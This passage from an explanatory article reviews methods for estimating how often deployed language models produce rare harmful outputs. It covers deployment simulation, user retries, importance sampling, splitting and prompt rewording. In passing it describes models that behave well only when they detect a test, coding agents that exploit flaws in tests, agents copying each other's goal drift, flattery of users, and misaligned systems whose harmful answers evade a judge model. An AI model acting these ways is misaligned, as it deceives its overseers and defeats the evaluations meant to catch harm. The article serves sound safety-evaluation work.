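OpenAI states that the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The paper by Williams and colleagues instead gives a threshold of 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000, for detecting a new kind of misbehavior in GPT-5.4. A behavior at that rate would occur about 20 times in 700,000 conversations. The researchers assumed that their audit finds anything that occurs at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehavior at once.

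At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behavior that occurs in 1 in 200,000 would appear 12,500 times a day, and one that occurs in 1 in 35,000 would appear about 71,000 times. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, but it would happen about 250 times a day if each message counted as a conversation. Williams and colleagues make the general point that simulations can miss rare failures. To measure rarer behaviors, they suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias, a form of importance sampling.

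The sampled conversations also leave out much of the traffic. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, API traffic, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Separately, they tested whether the method could work for coding agents, using about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees. A second model imitated the tools' responses, because letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm they were studying. When the second model had access to the original code and records of past tool responses, another model could tell simulated runs from real ones only about half the time.

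Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of other users' conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a less accurate substitute. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

### When users change what they ask

Both forecasting methods assume that future queries will resemble past ones. According to United Nations University, the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% in a year. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the chatbot more often and for a wider range of tasks over time.

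A small change in the mix of queries can greatly change how often a rare behavior occurs. Suppose a behavior occurs once in a billion responses to current queries. A new feature then attracts a kind of request that makes up 0.1% of traffic and elicits the behavior once in 1,000 responses. The overall rate rises to about one in a million, a thousand times higher, and no sample of older conversations could have shown this increase.

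In the GPT-5 data, misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues compared replies to older and newer conversations and found that the age of the conversations had a fairly small effect. They warn that this result is weak evidence about a model with substantially new abilities.

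People who want a harmful answer change their queries on purpose, while the attackers that Jones and colleagues simulated wrote all their queries in advance. A working query that was one in 100,000 in the test may become common once it spreads.

### When outputs depend on one another

The expected number of cases is Np whether or not the samples are independent, but dependence changes how the cases cluster. In the one-in-a-billion example, 2.5 independent cases a day would soon attract attention. If the same cases came in groups of 1,000, a group would appear about once in 400 days, and there would be a 40% chance of a year without any. A year without incidents would then be weak evidence of a low rate, and 1,000 failures at once may do more harm than the same number spread over a year.

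A shared system prompt produces such groups. Suppose 10,000 companies each use their own prompt for 1,000 conversations a day, and one prompt elicits a harmful action half the time while the others never do. The overall rate is 1 in 20,000, but all of the roughly 500 daily cases occur at one company. A test of 100 prompts chosen at random has a 1% chance of including the harmful one.

Agents that read one another's messages can be more strongly dependent. If one agent misbehaves and describes what it did, its message enters the other agents' context and may make them much more likely to do the same. The experiment by Menon and colleagues is consistent with this, since some models that rarely drifted from their goal on their own continued to drift when they took over from an agent that had already drifted.

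Suppose each agent that misbehaves sends messages to three others. If each recipient copies the behavior with probability 0.2, each case leads to 0.6 more on average, so chains die out after an average of 2.5 cases in total. If the probability is 0.4, each case leads to 1.2 more on average, and about 44% of incidents start a chain that keeps growing until it runs out of agents. A test of single agents measures how often one starts misbehaving, but not how readily others copy it. In this example, the copying probability determines whether an incident stays within a few agents or can spread to thousands.

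### Users who retry until satisfied

Jones and colleagues assume in their aggregate risk that the model answers each query once, but users often ask again if they don't like the answer. A user who regenerates until a good answer appears is running best-of-n and acting as the scorer, which adds selection to a process that otherwise has none.

Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request 1% of the time. If 1,000 people each ask once, about ten get an answer. If they each try up to 100 times, about 630 do. The rate per response is still 1%, so a developer who only tracks that rate would miss the change. For persistent users, the relevant measure is the chance of at least one success over all their attempts.

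Retrying can also select for errors that a user finds pleasing. If a model endorses someone's mistaken theory in 5% of its answers, a person who generates up to ten answers and stops at the first endorsement gets one 40% of the time. Similarly, software that reruns a coding agent until its program passes the tests selects for programs that pass, whether they are correct or exploit flaws in the tests.

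Most people complain, rephrase or add details instead of repeating the same query. The model's input then includes its earlier refusals or mistakes along with the new message, so p changes from one attempt to the next. Deployment Simulation covers part of this, because the replayed conversations include whatever the user had already written. But it generates only one reply from the new model, so it can't show how a user would respond to that reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were of how often misbehavior occurs per reply, not how often a determined user eventually gets it.

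## Estimating probabilities too small to observe

The bound np is reassuring only if p is known to be small, and ordinary testing cannot establish this for very rare outputs. Even if 10,000 samples contain no harmful answer, p could still be about 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three. At that rate, a search over 1,000 samples could return a harmful answer 26% of the time.

### The cost of plain sampling

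The obvious way to estimate p is to draw N samples and count the cases. The expected count is Np, and chance typically moves it up or down by about √(Np), so the relative error is about 1/√(Np). An error of 10% therefore requires around 100 cases, which takes 100/p samples:

| Probability p | Samples for a 10% error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 100 million |
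| 1 in a billion | 100 billion |

At mid-2025 rates, ChatGPT would take 40 days to write 100 billion answers, and a person or program would have to check each one. If a behavior occurs on average once in a billion samples, it takes about 3 billion samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

### Drawing from an altered model

Importance sampling, a technique that analysts in finance and manufacturing also use for rare events, avoids most of this cost. It draws samples from an altered model in which the behavior is common, then corrects for the alteration:

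1. Draw N outputs from the altered model.
2. Give a weight of zero to every output that doesn't show the behavior.
3. Give every other output a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.
4. Average the N weights. The result is the estimate of p.

Step 3 is possible because a computer can calculate the probability of any text, even one the model would almost never write. Nobody can add up the probabilities of all harmful texts, because there are far too many. The average is correct because an output that the altered model produces 1,000 times as often as the original model counts for a thousandth as much.

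Suppose a model leaks a password once in a million answers, and does so in two ways. It states the password once in 10 million answers and hides it in a poem nine times in 10 million. The table compares two altered models, one that amplifies both kinds of leak equally and one that mostly amplifies the plain statement:

| Output | Original model | Even alteration | Weight | Uneven alteration | Weight |
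|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the password | 1 in 10 million | 5% | 0.000002 | 50% | 0.0000002 |
| Hides it in a poem | 9 in 10 million | 45% | 0.000002 | 0.001% | 0.09 |
| No leak | nearly 100% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

With the even alteration, about half the samples have a weight of two in a million and the rest have a weight of zero, so the average is close to the correct answer, one in a million. A hundred samples give an error of about 10%, and the original model would need 100 million samples to be as accurate.

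With the uneven alteration, 1,000 samples contain no poem 99% of the time. The estimate is then about one in 10 million, which is ten times too low. The error can't be detected from the sample, because the sample contains around 500 leaks that all have the same weight. In the other 1% of cases, a poem turns up, and its weight of 0.09 makes the estimate about 90 times too high. The average over many repetitions is correct, but almost every individual estimate is wrong.

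Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error:

squared relative error = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

r is the probability of the behavior under the altered model. D measures how unevenly the altered model amplifies the ways the behavior can occur, and is zero if it amplifies them all by the same factor. In the example, r is about one half for both alterations, but D is zero for the even one and about 40,500 for the uneven one. The uneven one therefore needs about 8 million samples for a 10% error. So an altered model can show the behavior often and still be a bad choice for sampling.

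The ideal altered model would produce only outputs that show the behavior, each 1/p times as often as the original does. A search that samples the original model until an answer passes a check draws from this same distribution. A single sample from it would be enough to calculate p exactly, but constructing the distribution directly requires knowing p.

The altered model must also give some probability to every harmful output that the original can produce. A cut-off such as top-p may exclude some of these outputs, and taking more samples will not correct the resulting error in the estimate.

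### Rare prompts and rare answers

A behavior can be rare because few prompts trigger it or because the model seldom shows it on any given prompt. For example, one model might always respond harmfully to one prompt in a million and never to the others, while another has a one-in-a-million chance of responding harmfully to any prompt. With one answer per prompt, both produce one harmful answer per million on average.

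Best-of-1,000 can raise the noisy model's risk to about one in 1,000 on any prompt, but it leaves the brittle model's risk unchanged, at 100% on the bad prompts and zero on the rest. To apply the factor-of-n bound to a particular request, a developer needs that request's elicitation probability, which is a probability over outputs. To forecast the total harm in a deployment, the developer also needs the average over prompts.

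Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the probability that a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and ran them at temperature zero, so each input always led to the same output. The inputs came from eight simple distributions, such as random English words, random Spanish tokens and strings of hexadecimal digits.

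To get reference probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. They chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each estimation method a budget of about 65,000 model runs. Plain sampling with that budget would usually find no case of even the most common targets.

Wu and Hilton's importance sampling changed the inputs but not the model. It favored inputs that raised the target token's score and weighted each one by the ratio of its original probability to its altered probability. On the four-layer model, the better of two versions had a typical error of a factor of about 5, compared with about 14 for giving every token the same estimate. This error ranged from under 3 to over 10 depending on the input distribution. Wu and Hilton also reduced these errors with a correction fitted to tokens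 with known probabilities, which a developer facing a new behavior would not have.

Another method estimated the probability without finding any input that produces the target token. It recorded the model's internal state just before the model chose a token, for about 65,000 random inputs. It split each state into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, which made about 4.3 billion artificial states. The estimate was the share of these states that led to the target token. Importance sampling did better. Drawing more inputs did not close the gap, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

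These estimates matter because a probability can be easy to work out even when searching for examples is hopeless. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but treating the codes as random gives a good estimate of how likely each one is.

The reference values are uncertain for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its reference value has a standard error of about 48%. That value is still precise enough to reveal an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten.

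### Rare answers to a fixed request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, held each request fixed and studied the model's possible answers. They gave five post-trained models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get around the models' training, and drew 10,000 answers to each request.

When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Tests with few samples can also rank models wrongly. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B in such tests, but it answered more of the requests harmfully after about 1,000 samples.

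For importance sampling, Angell and colleagues made altered copies of each model that refused less often. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the copy expected to give the steadiest estimates, and mixed the original model's probabilities back in to help steady them. For most requests, estimates from 1,000 samples of the altered copy agreed with those from 10,000 samples of the original model. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

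They also tested two models for flattery and invented facts, with 20 leading but harmless questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behavior, flattery.

The check behind these results becomes weak at about one in 10,000, because 10,000 plain samples then contain only one case on average. Even at one in 1,000, they contain about ten cases, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. Angell and colleagues excluded requests from the comparison when plain sampling found no cases. Some of their estimates are far lower, such as five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, and 10,000 samples are too few to distinguish that figure from one in a million.

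Another model judged whether the answers were harmful, and its false positives limit how low an estimate can go. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a million, correctly applied importance sampling will converge on at least one in a million, however rare real harm is. Harmful answers that the judge misses lower the estimate. Angell and colleagues note that a capable misaligned system might write harmful answers that evade detection.

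Yang and colleagues checked much lower probabilities by choosing events they could also measure another way. They studied more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a Gemma-2 model (about 2.6 billion). For each event, they adjusted the weights of a copy of the model until the event became common, while a penalty kept the copy close to the original. Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of the behavior to construct the altered model, but this one needs only a measure that tends to rise as the event gets closer.

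For events that involve particular tokens appearing in the text, with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation used to adjust the copy. At 800 times the efficiency, estimating a probability of one in a billion with a 10% error would still take the equivalent of about 125 million plain samples.

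Rougher estimates take far fewer samples. On GPT-2 Small, with 128 samples from the adjusted copy, about 95% of estimates for a typical event with a probability below one in 10 million fell within a factor of 16 of the reference. That is still accurate enough to tell one in a billion from one in a million, which may be all a developer needs to decide whether a search over 1,000 samples is safe.

Yang and colleagues warn that the weights they observe cannot show that the altered model covers ways of reaching the event that are missing from their samples. Comparing the estimate with a reference probability can reveal such a miss, but real dangers have no reference probability. The evidence for probabilities as low as one in a billion therefore comes from modest models and from events chosen because their probabilities could be checked. For harmful answers from ordinary post-trained models,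 estimates have been checked only down to about one in 10,000.

### Splitting a rare event into common steps

Another approach divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose one random prompt in 10,000 makes a model write more than 50,000 tokens. A tester could estimate this probability as follows:

1. Run 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the longest answers. The shortest of those answers, perhaps 2,000 tokens, sets a threshold.
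2. Make small random changes to the 100 prompts until there are 1,000 again, accepting only changes that keep the answer above the threshold and preserve the relative probabilities of the prompts.
3. Keep the 100 longest again, which raises the threshold, and repeat.
4. After three rounds of keeping the top tenth, count how many of the 1,000 prompts produce more than 50,000 tokens. If 10% do, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000.

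This method is repeated selection with a record of the fraction each round kept. Each factor of one tenth has a random error of about 9%, so the product of the four has an error of about 19%, or somewhat more because the altered prompts resemble one another. The example uses a few thousand runs, while plain sampling would need about 280,000 for the same error.

Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's models and reference probabilities, using the models' internal states instead of prompts. They wanted to fix two problems with the earlier methods. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero, and recombining internal states gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

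Splitting had less bias than recombining states and a lower error on a logarithmic scale at all three model sizes. Recombining states did better when the scoring rule penalized underestimates heavily, because overestimates are safer than underestimates. A weakness of splitting is that the search may reach internal states that no actual text would produce.

Splitting doesn't require access to a model's weights if the tester can score its answers. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it on ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the commercial models, they needed only prompts and answers. A fixed procedure turned random numbers into prompts, using the vocabulary of a separate, openly available model.

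Eshra and colleagues looked for extremely long answers and, on the open-weight models, for endless repetition. Both waste computing power, and both vary in degree, which splitting needs to set its thresholds. They report that the method elicited severe behavior and estimated its probability with as few as 200 runs. An estimate from so few runs must be rough. With 100 prompts per round, each factor of one tenth has a random error of about 30%.

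Splitting can't rank samples by a behavior that either happens or doesn't. To use splitting to estimate how often a model deletes a user's files, for example, the tester would need a score that rises as the model gets closer to deleting them.

### The choice of prompts

A probability over inputs depends on both the model and the chosen distribution of prompts. Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates varied substantially with the model that supplied the vocabulary. They describe the results as controlled measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in use.

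Ordinary rewording can matter as much as the choice of model. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, keeping the meaning and not trying to get around the models' safeguards. For the Phi-4 request with an estimated probability of five in a trillion, one rewrite had an estimate of 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher. If the original estimate is right, a best-of-million search on the original wording would return a harmful answer with a probability of at most five in a million. A search over 1,000 samples from the rewrite could return one 78% of the time.

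The tiny estimate for the original wording may be wrong, since the altered model may have missed the usual ways Phi-4 would answer harmfully. The high estimates for rewrites have better support. For a subset of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 plain samples each for the original wording and the rewrite with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B.

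An average over wordings depends mostly on the worst ones. If users were equally likely to choose any of the 26 versions of the Phi-4 request, the average probability of a harmful answer would be at least 6 in 100,000, even if 25 of the versions never produced one. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what users will see. Estimates for many wordings can be used in forecasts for new queries, like those of Jones and colleagues. Their forecasts mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence because measuring the real risk by sampling required too much computation.

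Wu and Hilton consider a harder case, a model that looks for signs of a test and behaves well only when it finds them. They suggest drawing test inputs from a distribution wide enough to give some probability to anything the model might encounter in deployment. The tester would estimate how often the model does something catastrophic on these inputs, defining catastrophe so strictly that the model could not meet the definition by accident.

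A wider test distribution requires a lower estimate. Suppose every input is at most K times as likely in deployment as in the test distribution. The probability of a catastrophe in deployment is then at most K times the estimate, by the same argument that limits a quantilizer. With K = 1,000, an estimate of one in a billion only guarantees a rate of at most one in a million, which still allows up to 2,500 cases a day at ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume. K would probably be far larger for a distribution that covers everything users might type, so the estimates would have to be far below one in a billion, the lowest probability these studies have checked.
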